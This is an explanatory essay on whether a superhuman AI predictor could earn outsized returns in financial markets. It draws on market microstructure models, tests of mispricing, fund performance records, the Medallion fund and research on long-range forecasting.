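The model has one asset whose value changes at random each round. Every human investor receives a private signal equal to the true value plus some error. Naive humans use their own signals correctly but overlook what they could infer from the price about everyone else's. Sophisticated humans use both their signals and the price, and they think about how others trade. A level-1 investor assumes the other sophisticated investors are naive, a level-2 investor assumes they are level 1, and so on up to full rationality.

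The AI traders get no private signal. Each tries out a set of rules that specify how much to buy at each price, keeps a running score of each rule's profits, and picks high-scoring rules more often. Dou and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the learning process, all the AI traders converge on the rule that a perfectly rational investor would use if she could see only the price.

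Fully rational humans always earn more than these AI traders. Naive humans also earn more when noise trading is heavy, because the AI can judge value only from the price, which is then a poor guide. The AI can earn more than naive humans only when noise trading is light and the humans' signals are moderately precise. If the signals are very precise, humans gain more from seeing them directly than the AI gains from inferring them from the price. If they are very imprecise, the price contains too little information for the AI to learn from.

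In Dou and colleagues' numerical example, humans make up 60% of investors, half of the humans are naive, and the asset's value has a spread of 1. Their theorems imply that naive humans win if the spread of noise trading exceeds 0.3. If that spread is below 0.15, the AI wins within a certain range of signal quality.

They also prove that as the number of AI traders using the same learned rule grows, each one's profit falls to zero. Returns on trading strategies that use language models to read the news have fallen as such models have spread, though there are other possible explanations.

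These theorems have little bearing on a superhuman predictor, because the AI loses for lack of information rather than intelligence. By the end of training, it reasons perfectly from everything it can see. The fully rational human reasons just as well and sees the same price, but she also has a private signal, so we should expect her to win. Dou and colleagues designed the model this way to isolate what learning from prices can achieve by itself. If the AI had the signals and the humans had only the price, the AI would win by the same reasoning.

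The model does still apply to a machine that has unlimited intelligence but no source of facts except prices. Such a machine would lose to a rational person who had those prices and some private knowledge. The model does not cover a predictor that reads company filings, shipping records and scientific papers better than anyone else, since it would in effect have made a private signal out of public data.

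### Whether the best predictor ends up with the money

Other theorists study which investors still have any wealth after a very long time. In *Can artificial intelligence beat the stock market?*, Song and Jain (2022) modeled an economy with traditional investors and AI investors who predict the future more accurately. They concluded that better prediction does not guarantee that the AI investors beat the market in the long run. Depending on the market's structure and parameters, the AI investors may even be left with no wealth.

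Older work shows how the better forecaster can be the one to disappear. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) starts from an earlier result that among investors who save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything. If nobody follows that rule, the most accurate predictors need not become the richest.

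If a trader knows that she has a 60% chance of winning each of 100 even-money bets, the logarithmic rule is to stake 20% of her wealth each time. If she does so and wins 60 of the bets, each dollar grows to $7.49. If she instead stakes half her wealth each time, each dollar shrinks to about 3 cents, even though her forecasts are just as good and she wins the same 60 bets.

How much an investor saves also matters. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied economies where people can trade claims on every possible future event. Survival in these economies depends on patience as well as beliefs, so an accurate investor who spends too much can lose out to a less accurate one who saves. Among equally patient investors, the most accurate survive, but this result can fail when investors have no way to bet on some events.

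These exceptions support optimists less than the title of Song and Jain's paper might suggest. A machine that can forecast prices can presumably also work out how much to stake, and its owners can choose to reinvest its profits. Showing that superior prediction does not guarantee success is also much weaker than showing that success is unlikely. And survival theory concerns the very long run, so it gives no estimate of how much the predictor could earn in its first year or first ten.

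### What the models leave out

In Kyle's model, market makers know how accurate the informed trader is and set λ accordingly. A new and much better predictor might surprise them. Suppose they have set prices for a lone trader with a correlation of 0.1, so that each share of net buying moves the price a tenth as much as in the original example. A perfect predictor could then make $2.5 million a round, ten times the supposed maximum. But on a $5 gap it would have to order a million shares, about seven times a typical total order, and market makers would soon notice.

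If the predictor kept its orders to the size market makers were used to, it would still make $475,000 a round on average. Only $25,000 of that would come from noise traders. The other $450,000 would come from market makers, who could not sustain such losses for long, so the extra profit would last only until they raised λ or stopped trading.

There is evidence that real markets react more slowly than the market in Kyle's model. Ahern (2018), in *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, used records of illegal insider trades to test whether standard measures of market conditions can detect informed trading. When the insiders' information was long-lived, none of the illiquidity measures he considered, including estimates of λ, detected their trading. This suggests that a patient informed trader can avoid much of the response the model predicts. A predictor that traded thousands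 of stocks every day would be harder to miss than someone with a single tip, because market makers would notice their losses even if they could not tell who was causing them.

The models also treat noise trading as fixed. Real investors who lost far more than before might trade less, move into index funds or hire better forecasters of their own, and each of these would reduce what the informed trader could earn. The informed trader in Kyle's model also never runs out of money or worries about risk, and she is sure to collect when the true value comes out at the end of the round. If the true value took ten years to come out, she would have to keep her capital tied up for ten years to earn the same profit.

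Kyle's formula also leaves out copying. *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market*, an essay in the finance newsletter Capital Gains, points out that a trader who uses a profitable pattern leaves traces from which others can learn it. In its example, a trader can make $1 million a year with a 50% chance of being copied each year, or $500,000 with a 20% chance. If copying ends the profit, the first choice earns about $2 million on average before that happens and the second about $2.5 million, so the trader earns more by trading more gently than Kyle's formula recommends.

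According to the essay, trading is also probably not the best use of such ability. A machine that understood investors well enough to predict their trades could persuade them, and many other people, to buy things, and the largest software fortunes have come from selling advertising. A low limit on trading profits would therefore not limit a superhuman predictor's total earnings.

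## What price tests and fund records can detect

Optimists mostly rely on two kinds of data: tests in which past prices failed to predict returns, and the records of professional fund managers. These data count against a superior predictor only if they would have been different in a market with large errors for it to exploit. In the 1980s the economist Lawrence Summers calculated that the price tests would give almost the same results in one such market.

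### A large mispricing that price tests miss

Summers (1986), in *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?*, imagined a price that drifts far from value and returns slowly:

log price = log value + gap

Each month, the gap between price and value keeps 98% of its previous size and a random shock is added, so an error takes about three years to halve. The gap has a variance of 0.08, or a standard deviation of about 0.28, so in roughly a third of months the price is at least a third too high or a quarter too low. Value also changes as news arrives, with a variance of 0.001 a month.

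The excess return in any month is the effect of news plus the change in the gap between price and value. Prices that are too high tend to fall back, so a high return one month should predict a slightly lower return the next.

1. The monthly change in the gap has a variance of 2 × 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0032. Adding the news gives 0.0042, close to the 0.004 that Summers took from actual share returns.
2. The covariance between one month's return and the next is −0.02² × 0.08 = −0.000032.
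3. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a correlation of −0.0076. Summers, working with 0.004, got −0.008.

Even if returns were random, a researcher with 50 years of monthly data would typically measure a correlation of about 0.04 in either direction, five times the real effect of 0.008. To have an even chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level, she needs 1.96/√*n* to fall to 0.008, where *n* is the number of months. That takes about 60,000 months, or "just over 5000 years" in Summers's words, and about 5,500 years without his rounding. The effect is this hard to detect even though three-quarters of the monthly movement in this market's prices is error.

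Studies of company announcements would not expose the error either. Researchers often cite them as evidence of efficiency because they show that prices react to news almost at once and do not drift predictably afterwards. Prices in Summers's market also react at once, but they start from the wrong level.

Summers found a real case where anyone could calculate the pricing error. The finance researcher Steven Schaefer had shown that a British government bond called Electricity 3% was certain to do worse than a mixture of other bonds, whatever tax its owner paid. But the returns of the bond and the mixture did not move exactly together, and because of this noise a standard test of average returns could not detect the difference.

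### What changes for someone who can see value

Summers also considered a tester who knows the true value and checks whether returns are higher when the price is below it. In his example, she has about an even chance of detecting the error with 50 years of data. With unrounded figures, she needs 42 years, about 1/130 of the data needed by a tester who doesn't know the value.

His calculation uses a single price, which can represent the whole market, but researchers can also pool data from many companies. Suppose 500 companies each have a gap like the one above, the gaps move independently, and news about each company has ten times the variance of news about the market. The same formulas then give the following times for a 50% chance of detection.

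| What the tester can see | One market-wide price | 500 separate companies |
|---|---|---|
| Past prices only | 5,500 years | 109 years |
| Past prices and true values | 42 years | 3 months |

In the market with 500 companies, researchers could study prices for a century and miss errors that a trader who valued companies correctly would confirm in about three months. In real markets, gaps between price and value partly move together and nobody knows value exactly, so the trader would need longer. Still, a price test that finds no errors is little evidence about a predictor whose advantage lies in judging what companies are worth.

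It also explains how such errors could survive. Traders would normally remove an error by betting against it, but those who look for errors in past prices face the same noise as the researchers. Summers added that even a trader who noticed an error would hesitate to bet heavily against it, because the expected gain is small compared with the monthly swings in price.

He accepted that earning excess returns from public information is extremely difficult, and objected only to the conclusion that prices must therefore be close to value. Pessimists reject the same inference in the optimist argument.

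### Replies to Summers

A test's inability to detect an error does not show that the error exists. Summers conceded this and offered indirect evidence instead, such as the large premiums over the market price that companies pay in takeovers. In his published discussion of Summers's paper, Robert Stambaugh observed that the tests researchers have can often detect only certain kinds of departure from a hypothesis. Past prices remain good evidence against errors that correct themselves within days, because such errors leave much stronger traces.

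A researcher can also shorten the test by using returns over longer periods than a month. In Summers's market, the correlation between one four-year return and the next is about −0.21, nearly 30 times as strong as the monthly correlation. Although there are far fewer four-year periods, using them reduces the time needed from 5,500 years to about 350, which is still long enough to support his argument. The predictability that Fama reported for returns over two to ten years could come from similar gaps between price and value, but the joint-hypothesis problem leaves the cause uncertain.

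For a superior predictor, the most important reply concerns what counts as an error. De Long (1992) and a co-author found that the large swings in US share prices over the previous century matched the values an investor would have calculated by assuming that dividends would keep growing at their long-run past average. That was a reasonable method for someone who did not know the true long-run growth rate, and even a century of dividends is not enough to estimate that rate precisely.

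On this account, as in Martin and Nagel's model, many apparent errors are visible only in hindsight. To profit from them, a predictor would have needed to know something about growth that was not in the dividend record, such as which technologies would succeed.

### Fund managers against their index

The best-known record of fund managers' performance is SPIVA, a regular scorecard from the index company S&P Dow Jones Indices. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) found that 67% of actively managed funds investing in large US companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in the whole of 2025. In the same half-year, 74% of funds investing in medium-sized companies and 69% of those investing in small companies did worse than their indices.

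Managers did better elsewhere, with only 38% of emerging-market funds and 35% of funds that hold small companies outside the United States trailing their benchmarks. Ganti and colleagues suggest that some of these managers gained by holding types of share that happened to beat their benchmark, so half a year of good results is weak evidence of skill.

Active funds do worse over long periods. SPIVA found that 95% of US share funds trailed a broad US index over the 20 years to 2025, as Swedroe reports in *Active Management's Persistent Failure*. Morningstar found that just 5% of active funds holding large, fast-growing US companies survived for ten years and beat their passive alternatives, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026).

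Fees don't fully explain these results. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 67% of the large-company accounts that managers ran for institutions trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 even before fees.

The share of managers who trail the market depends partly on arithmetic. All investors together own the whole market, so their average return before costs is the market's return. If they all used the same superhuman predictor, they would each earn the market's return before fees and less after, and SPIVA would show nearly every fund trailing. The share of trailing funds would therefore reveal a predictor's ability only if most other investors lacked it.

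Repeated success by the same managers is a better sign of skill. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that only 4.5% of the large-company funds in the top half of performers in the first year stayed there in each of the next four. If rankings were random, 6.25% would have stayed there.

Small advantages would be hard to detect in fund records. Suppose a manager truly beats the index by an average of 2 percentage points a year, but her yearly lead has a standard deviation of 6 points. She would need about 35 years of results to have an even chance of passing the usual statistical test. If her true lead were 20 points, she would need only about four months. Fund records should therefore reveal enormous skill quickly, provided that the fund's investors receive the gains.

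### Skill that never reaches the investors

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) gives a good reason why investors might not receive the gains from a fund manager's skill. In its model, investors move their money into funds that have done well. As a fund grows, its manager runs out of good opportunities and her orders move prices further, so her excess return shrinks as a percentage of the fund. Investors keep adding money until they can expect no excess return after fees. Good performance therefore does not persist in this model, even though some managers are much more skilled than others.

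Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*, turned this idea into a way of measuring skill. If the manager actively invests *q* dollars, her lead over her benchmark is *a* − *bq*, where *a* is her lead on the first dollar and *b* is how quickly size reduces it. Her yearly gain is

*q*(*a* − *bq*)

which reaches its maximum of *a*²/(4*b*) when *q* = *a*/(2*b*). Kyle's informed trader faces the same problem when she decides how many shares to buy.

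Suppose a manager beats the benchmark by 10% on her first dollar, and her lead on all the money she actively invests falls by one percentage point for each extra $100 million. She does best by actively investing $500 million, on which she beats the benchmark by 5%, or $25 million a year. If she charges a 1% fee, investors will keep adding money until the fund holds $2.5 billion, and she will put the extra $2 billion in an index. Her $25 million gain is then 1% of the fund, so the fee takes all of it and her investors earn the benchmark return.

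Now suppose her lead on the first dollar is 20%. She actively invests $1 billion and gains $100 million a year, and the fund grows to $10 billion. Her investors still earn only the benchmark return, although she takes four times as much money from the market as before.

Berk and van Binsbergen therefore measured skill in dollars, by multiplying each fund's size by its return above its benchmark before fees. In their example, Peter Lynch beat his benchmark by 2% a month in his first five years running Fidelity's Magellan fund, when it held about $40 million, so he gained $800,000 a month. In his last five years his lead was a tenth as large, at 0.2% a month, but the fund had grown to over $10 billion, so he gained more than $20 million a month, more than 25 times as much.

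Berk and van Binsbergen compared each fund with a mixture of Vanguard index funds available at the time, while SPIVA uses indices that have no running costs. On average, funds gained about $3.2 million a year, and differences between them persisted for as long as ten years. Investors as a group earned almost exactly the benchmark return after fees, as the theory predicts. About half of the $3.2 million came from spreading investors' money across many shares, which a cheap index fund also does, so picking shares and timing the market earned only about $1.6 million.

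CXO Advisory points out that the average fund gained $270,000 a month while the median fund lost $20,000, so most of the gains came from a minority of funds. This is in tension with an estimate in the working-paper version, Berk and Green (2002), that about 80% of managers had enough skill to earn back their fees. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the original model mishandles investment gains or losses that push a fund away from its best size, and proposes a replacement.

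Even if the model needs revision, its main lesson holds: managers can be skilled even when their investors earn no excess return. The optimist argument therefore needs evidence about how many dollars skilled managers take from the market, and those amounts are small for most mutual funds. But a firm with a much better predictor would have little reason to sell its gains to the public for a 1% fee.

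### The Medallion fund

The mathematician Jim Simons founded Renaissance Technologies in 1982. Its Medallion fund, which the firm has kept mostly for its own employees, averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* adds that the fund had no losing year before fees in that time. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* gives the same average and puts the total trading profit at $100 billion. The fund is secretive, and both accounts draw on *The Man Who Solved the Market*, a 2019 book by Gregory Zuckerman, so they are not independent.

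If the Medallion Fund's figures are right, luck is a very poor explanation for them. Even a fund with a 70% chance of making money each year would go 31 years without a loss only about once in 63,000 attempts, and most funds that did so would not average close to 66% a year. *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*, by the finance professor Bradford Cornell, concluded that there was "no adequate rational market explanation" for the record. Calvello (2020) replied in *The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend* that this conclusion revealed more about Cornell's thinking than about the fund.

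Renaissance limits Medallion's size, which greatly affects its total profit. At 66% a year with no fees or withdrawals, $1 million would have grown to $6.7 trillion in 31 years. The fund actually made $100 billion in total, or about $3.2 billion a year. At a 66% return, that implies an average of roughly $5 billion invested.

Renaissance also runs larger funds for outsiders, which have done less well than Medallion. Medallion gained 25% after fees in 2016, a slow year for the fund, while the outside funds that Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) lists gained 21.5% and 10.7%. Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (2020) reported that by mid-April 2020 Medallion was up 24% for the year, while three outside funds were down between 7% and 9%.

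For pessimists, Renaissance's Medallion fund shows that market prices allowed large profits that almost every other professional missed for three decades. Those competitors knew the profits existed and had every reason to look for them. Renaissance outperformed ordinary funds even though both were groups of humans with computers, so a predictor far beyond human level might find much more.

Optimists emphasize the size limit. A firm with the best known record in the industry could not apply its method to unlimited money, and its profits were huge for a few hundred people but small beside the budget of a large government. Morningstar treats the fund as a useful counterexample to market efficiency but thinks it offers investors few lessons because it "stands alone."

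Renaissance's Medallion fund is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can profit from better prediction, and some evidence that such profits are hard to turn into decisive power. But the limit on its size applies only to the pricing errors Renaissance knows how to exploit. A better predictor might find more errors of the same kind, or errors in the prices of large companies that take longer to correct and allow much larger investments. Medallion's record doesn't show how many of these errors exist.

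### Predictability that models fail to measure

Researchers now test prices with machine learning, which can search for much more complicated patterns than a single correlation. Their best models explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in monthly US market returns. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) argues that the predictable share may be far higher, because a model trained on limited data also learns noise.

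A small example shows how they estimate the difference. Suppose a forecaster predicts next month's excess return by averaging the last four. Each return contains unpredictable noise, and a quarter of that noise's variance remains in her forecast. If the returns were only noise, her forecasts would do worse than predicting zero every month. If they do exactly as well as predicting zero, a real pattern in the returns must have offset the error added by the noise.

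The learning gap, L, is the amount of noise that gets into the forecast, as a fraction of the noise in a single return. L equals 0.25 in this example. If R² is the share of variation that the forecasts explain on new data, Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough data,

true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

The forecaster's measured R² is zero, so the true share is at least 0.25/1.25, or 20%. She can calculate L without knowing anything about the hidden pattern, because L depends only on how her method weights past returns.

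Chen and colleagues applied the formula to 14 monthly series, including share returns, interest rates and inflation. They turned these series into as many as 20,000 signals, trained models on data from 1933 to 1989 and tested them on later data. After allowing for sampling error, they estimated that at least 9% of the variation in monthly market returns was predictable with one way of building the signals, and at least 19% with another. The best model they tried explained 2% of the variation.

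This difference would be worth a lot of money. Under a formula in the paper, a trader who knew the true pattern and accepted a standard deviation of 15% a year could earn an excess return of roughly 25% a year if the predictable share were 19%, but about 7% if it were 2%. Some of either return might be compensation for risk.

The estimate for market returns is less secure than the theorem behind it. The proof assumes that the noise in returns is unrelated to the signals at every date, past and future, but one of the signals is the ratio of dividends to share prices, which falls immediately when prices rise unexpectedly. Chen and colleagues checked their method on artificial series whose noise was unrelated to the signals, so those checks would not reveal this problem. Kelly also works for AQR, an investment firm that Malamud advises.

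Whether any trader could predict the missing part depends on why the models fall short. Chen and colleagues define the true share as what someone who already knew the pattern could predict, and they expect investors to face the same limits as researchers. They show that if the pattern consists of many small effects of random size, ridge regression, a standard method, already makes the best possible forecasts when properly tuned. In that case, only extra knowledge would improve the forecasts, as with Martin and Nagel's ideal investors.

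Other patterns may be easier to find with a better method. Chen and colleagues estimated that at least 10% of the variation in changes in the US Treasury bill rate was predictable. Ridge regression explained 5%, but a more flexible model that selected and combined signals explained the full 10%. For market returns, the same change of model raised the share only from 1% to 2%. Chen and colleagues say the remaining shortfall may mean that nobody has tried the right kind of model, or that the history is too short for any model to learn the pattern. A superior predictor could work out the right kind of model by reasoning, but if the history is too short, it would need knowledge from outside the 14 series.

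## Studies of long-lasting mispricing and long-range forecasts

Mispricings that last for years would help a superhuman predictor by giving it time to buy large stakes in large companies. Summers showed that tests on past returns would probably miss such mispricings. But the predictor could profit from them only if they are large and it can recognize them before other investors do, and even then it might wait years for the profit.

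### How far prices stray from value

In 1986 the economist Fischer Black suggested calling a market efficient when "the price is more than half of value and less than twice value." By that standard, a share worth $10 could trade at $6 or $19 in an efficient market. Black called the factor of two arbitrary, but he thought almost all markets met the standard almost all of the time.

Bouchaud, Ciliberti and colleagues (2017), in *Black was right*, tested this guess on share indices, bonds, currencies and commodities. They used daily futures prices from 1960 and monthly prices going back to about 1800 in some markets. For each date, they took an asset's return over a past period of between ten days and five years and subtracted its usual growth, estimated from the previous 20 years. Then they checked whether the remainder predicted the return over a following period one-fifth as long.

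High returns over past periods shorter than about two years mostly led to more high returns, while high returns over longer periods led to low ones. Prices seem to keep moving in the same direction for months and then reverse over years.

Bouchaud and colleagues estimated how far prices stray from a reference level by fitting a model in which a weak force pulls the price towards that level while short-lived trends also move it. The price was typically off by a factor of about 1.4 in the monthly data and 1.6 in the futures data. Without further disturbances, half the gap would close in about 5.5 years in the monthly data and 11 years in the futures data, compared with three years in Summers's example.

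These figures are rough because even two centuries of prices contain few episodes that last a decade, and Bouchaud and colleagues warn against taking the exact size of the gap too seriously. They also infer value from how prices behave instead of measuring it, so the joint-hypothesis problem applies to the reversals too. They work for Capital Fund Management, a firm that trades on patterns like these.

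### Shares that stay too cheap or too expensive

Cho and Polk (2024), in *Putting the Price in Asset Pricing*, compared share prices with the dividends and capital gains that followed. They based fair returns on the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), in which a share should earn more than others only if it moves more with the market.

Cho and Polk sorted US shares into five groups by a score they called adjusted value. A company scored highly if it was profitable and its shares were cheap relative to the assets in its accounts and moved little with the market. They followed each group for 15 years and added up its returns relative to the market, adjusting for time and risk. If a group starts out overpriced, its later returns must be too low, either because the price falls or because the dividends are small for the price paid.

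Using returns from 1948 to 2022, they estimated that the lowest-scoring group was 18% overpriced and the highest-scoring group 33% underpriced, a difference of about 52 percentage points. The table shows how much of this difference had appeared in returns after each number of years.

| Years after sorting | Difference adjusted for risk (points) | Difference without the risk adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|
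| 1 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 41.6 | 11.2 |
| 15 | 51.9 | 8.5 |

Someone who bought the cheap group and bet against the expensive one would have waited about five years for half of the risk-adjusted gain.

The last column illustrates that problem. Without the adjustment for risk, the difference after 15 years is only 8.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The risky, unprofitable companies did only slightly worse than the safe, profitable ones, but according to the CAPM the risky ones should have done much better. An investor who only wanted the highest return would have gained little by switching from the risky companies to the safe ones. To gain more, she would have had to borrow money to buy more of the safe shares.

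A different measure of risk can also make an apparent pricing error disappear. In *The Price is Almost Right*, Cohen, Polk and Vuolteenaho measured a company's risk by how closely its earnings followed those of the whole market. That measure explained the price levels of cheap and expensive shares well. Cho and Polk object that the older method relies on strong assumptions about returns, but they also found no clear mispricing when they sorted shares by cheapness alone. The difference was 27 points, with a margin of error about twice that.

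Cho and Polk's test can detect only large errors. They calculate that a group's price would typically have to be wrong by 20% to 40% before they could distinguish the error from chance, which they note lends some support to Black's generous definition. Smaller errors could last for years without the test detecting them, even with 75 years of data.

Cho and Polk also found that shares that have recently risen are overpriced on average, even though they tend to keep beating the market for a while. Even a trader who can judge value may therefore lose money betting against them before she makes any. They also found that companies that issue many new shares tend to be overpriced, which would make sense if managers sell shares when they think the price is too high. If so, some people can already recognize these errors, though managers know more about their own companies than outsiders do.

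### Too much optimism about growth

One explanation for long-lasting mispricing is that investors misjudge how fast companies will grow. Analysts regularly forecast each company's yearly earnings growth over the next three to five years. *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2024) averaged these forecasts across the S&P 500 for each month from December 1981 to December 2015, giving larger companies more weight.

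When analysts expected unusually fast long-term growth, share returns over the next five years were low. The average forecast of long-term growth accounted for 25% of the variation in five-year returns, while forecasts of the next year's earnings growth accounted for 3%.

Bordalo and colleagues argue that good news makes investors too hopeful about the distant future, so they pay too much for shares and lose money when earnings disappoint. They found that after analysts raised their long-term forecasts, companies tended to fall short of them. Long-term forecasts were very high during the internet boom of 1999–2000, before several years of poor returns. They fell sharply in the 2008 financial crisis, and high returns followed.

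If this is right, a trader could have seen from the available forecasts, without secret information, that the market was too expensive. But this is much easier to see afterwards. The sample covers fewer than eight separate five-year periods, and a trader in 1990 would have had only one of them to learn from. Martin and Nagel's ideal investors also make errors that look predictable to someone with later data.

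The forecasts also add little to what a trader could learn from prices. The ratio of share prices to dividends alone accounts for 48% of the variation in five-year returns, and adding the growth forecasts raises this to 52%. The forecasts are mainly useful as evidence of why the ratio predicts returns. If prices were high only because investors had become more willing to bear risk, there would be no obvious reason for earnings to fall short of forecasts as well.

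A trader also cannot simply bet against every big reaction to news. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2024), in *What Hundreds of Economic News Events Say About Belief Overreaction*, combined machine learning with an economic model to study how the market reacted to hundreds of events. They estimated that investors overreact to each kind of economic shock. But when an event contains conflicting signals, those overreactions can partly cancel out, leaving the market as a whole reacting too little.

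### What a slow gap pays

Suppose a trader knows for certain that a price is 28% below value, which is the typical gap in Summers's market. The gap closes by 2% of its size each month, so she expects to earn 0.57% in the first month. But news and new pricing errors move the price by about 6.5% in a typical month.

The next table shows her position over longer periods. Gaps and gains are in logarithms, as in Summers, and a loss means she earned less than a fair return.

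| Time held | Expected gain | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.57% | 47% |
| 1 year | 6.1% | 38% |
| 5 years | 20% | 29% |
| 10 years | 26% | 28% |

Although she is right about the value from the start, she has more than a one in four chance of being behind after ten years. The gaps that Bouchaud and colleagues estimated are larger but close more slowly, so they would pay even less in the first year, about 3% to 4%.

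She would do far better if she could value many companies. Suppose she finds 500 companies with gaps of 28%, half underpriced and half overpriced, and replaces each one as its gap closes. If the gaps and the news behave as in the earlier example with 500 separate companies, she expects to earn 6.8% a year on her positions, with a standard deviation of 1.8%. Her chance of a losing year is less than one in 10,000. Such steady profits would let her borrow heavily. With five dollars of positions for each dollar of her own, she would expect to earn about 34% a year before borrowing costs.

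That example assumes the gaps move independently, but real gaps probably move together much more. Bordalo and colleagues found that when analysts were hopeful about the whole market, the companies with the highest growth forecasts disappointed most. A trader who bet against all of those companies at once would be making one large bet instead of hundreds of small ones. In the late 1990s, she could have lost money on nearly all of them together for years before the boom ended.

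A predictor could invest large sums in long-lasting mispricings. In a $50 trillion market, positions worth 1% of the total would earn about $34 billion a year at 0.57% a month, more than the $20 billion that Kadan and Manela's estimate implies for all informed traders together. This assumes that the predictor's own trades don't narrow the price gaps. If they closed half of each gap, the predictor would earn about $17 billion.

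Perfect knowledge of the next five years would pay much more. In *Even God Would Get Fired as an Active Investor* (2016), Wesley Gray, who runs the investment firm Alpha Architect, simulated an investor with this knowledge. Every five years from 1927, the investor bought shares in whichever 50 of the 500 largest US companies would return the most over the next five years. This portfolio returned about 29% a year. It also lost about 76% of its value at one point in the Great Depression, and most clients would have fired the manager long before the five years were up.

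At 29% a year, $1 million takes 27 years to become $1 billion. A fund that started with $10 billion would need 18 years to reach $1 trillion, if it could keep buying without moving prices against itself. Borrowing could speed this up, but an investor whose debt equaled a third of her own money just before the worst fall would have lost everything.

Before fees, Renaissance's Medallion fund earned more than twice as much a year as Gray's investor, without perfect foresight, by trading often on small errors that corrected quickly. A trader who gets her money back within days can reuse it many times a year, while Gray's investor has to leave hers invested for five years. Someone who also foresaw the 1929 crash could have beaten Gray's 29% by selling before it. But optimists can fairly point out that even an impossibly good five-year forecast pays much less than people tend to imagine.

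### Forecasts several years ahead

A trader needs some idea of a company's distant future to recognize a gap between price and value. Suppose investors want 7% a year from a share whose dividends they expect to grow by 4% a year forever. About three-quarters of its value then comes from dividends more than ten years away, and almost half from dividends more than 25 years away. If the true growth rate is 5%, the share is worth 1.5 times as much as they think. A one-percentage-point error in expected growth is therefore enough to explain gaps as large as those Bouchaud and colleagues estimated.

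People forecast poorly at this range. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 15 years collecting political and economic forecasts from experts. Their accuracy fell towards chance at about five years out, and they did no better at long range than untrained people who read newspapers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, quoted in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, concluded from this that history is too complex to forecast and the task is "simply impossible." They also thought predicting the future value of individual shares was practically hopeless.

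Insofar as this argument relies on the experts' failure, it has the same weakness as the optimist argument about fund managers. Kahneman and Klein also make a better argument, which asks the reader to imagine that the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, and no amount of thought in 1850 could have predicted the sex of those eggs. The resulting forecast error is irreducible, at least for a forecaster who cannot measure such things in advance.

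Tetlock and three colleagues later checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some of which looked 25 years ahead. They chose two subjects that change slowly: which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts even 25 years ahead, depending on the subject, but nobody has shown that company profits are more like nuclear programs than borders in this respect.

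Over shorter periods, more skilled forecasters can also predict further ahead. Superforecasters are people whose measured records at assigning probabilities to events are among the best. In one large tournament, they were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other entrants were about events 100 days away. That is a big difference between groups of humans, but 300 days is much shorter than the years a slow gap takes to close.

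AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions, but as of late 2026 nobody knows how well they do at long range. They are too new for any of their five-year forecasts to be checked. Asking a current model to forecast 2015 as if it were 2010 would not settle the question, because its training data covers what happened, and this look-ahead bias would inflate its score. A proper test would need a capable model trained only on data from before the forecast date.

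Some evidence suggests that AI systems will do less well at long range than at short range. In a test about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" A long-range valuation depends on many such questions, such as what a carmaker will earn if batteries become much cheaper. AI and human forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, where past rates of change have been a bad guide. A good long-range investor would hope to find the largest pricing errors in new technologies.

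### Whether more intelligence helps at long range

Optimists can also argue that better forecasting systems won't help predict events that are far enough in the future. The most developed version of this argument is *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. They accept that AI will become far better than people at many tasks, but expect its advantage to shrink in long-range planning.

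Barak and Edelman argue that even the best possible forecasts become less accurate further into the future. At first, forecasting further ahead also takes more skill and data, so better forecasters have a growing advantage. But many real systems are chaotic, so tiny differences eventually have large effects. Beyond some range, no forecaster can beat a simple rule, such as expecting average weather for the time of year, and extra intelligence doesn't help. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be most useful at a middle range, just as computer models improve weather forecasts most from days to weeks ahead.

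Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors had scored 1.2 above. The company heads earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to long-range decisions, we should expect company heads to come from the top 0.1% on such tests.

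Critics replied that companies choose their leaders for many qualities at once, which lowers the average for each one. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose success depends equally on 16 unrelated traits, and companies choose the top one in a thousand people by the total. The average leader would be only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, almost the same as in the Swedish data, even though every trait matters. The scores also come from a range where the best people are a few standard deviations above average, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside it.

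Another critic disputed the use of chaos theory, arguing that a chaotic system's starting point stops mattering only if the system keeps returning to the same limited set of states, as weather does. The critic said economies don't do this, since wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries and an early advantage can last. Barak answered that such growth is the predictable part of the future and that a fairly simple rule forecasts it best. Complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, so the simple rule provides most of the predictive power over a long period.

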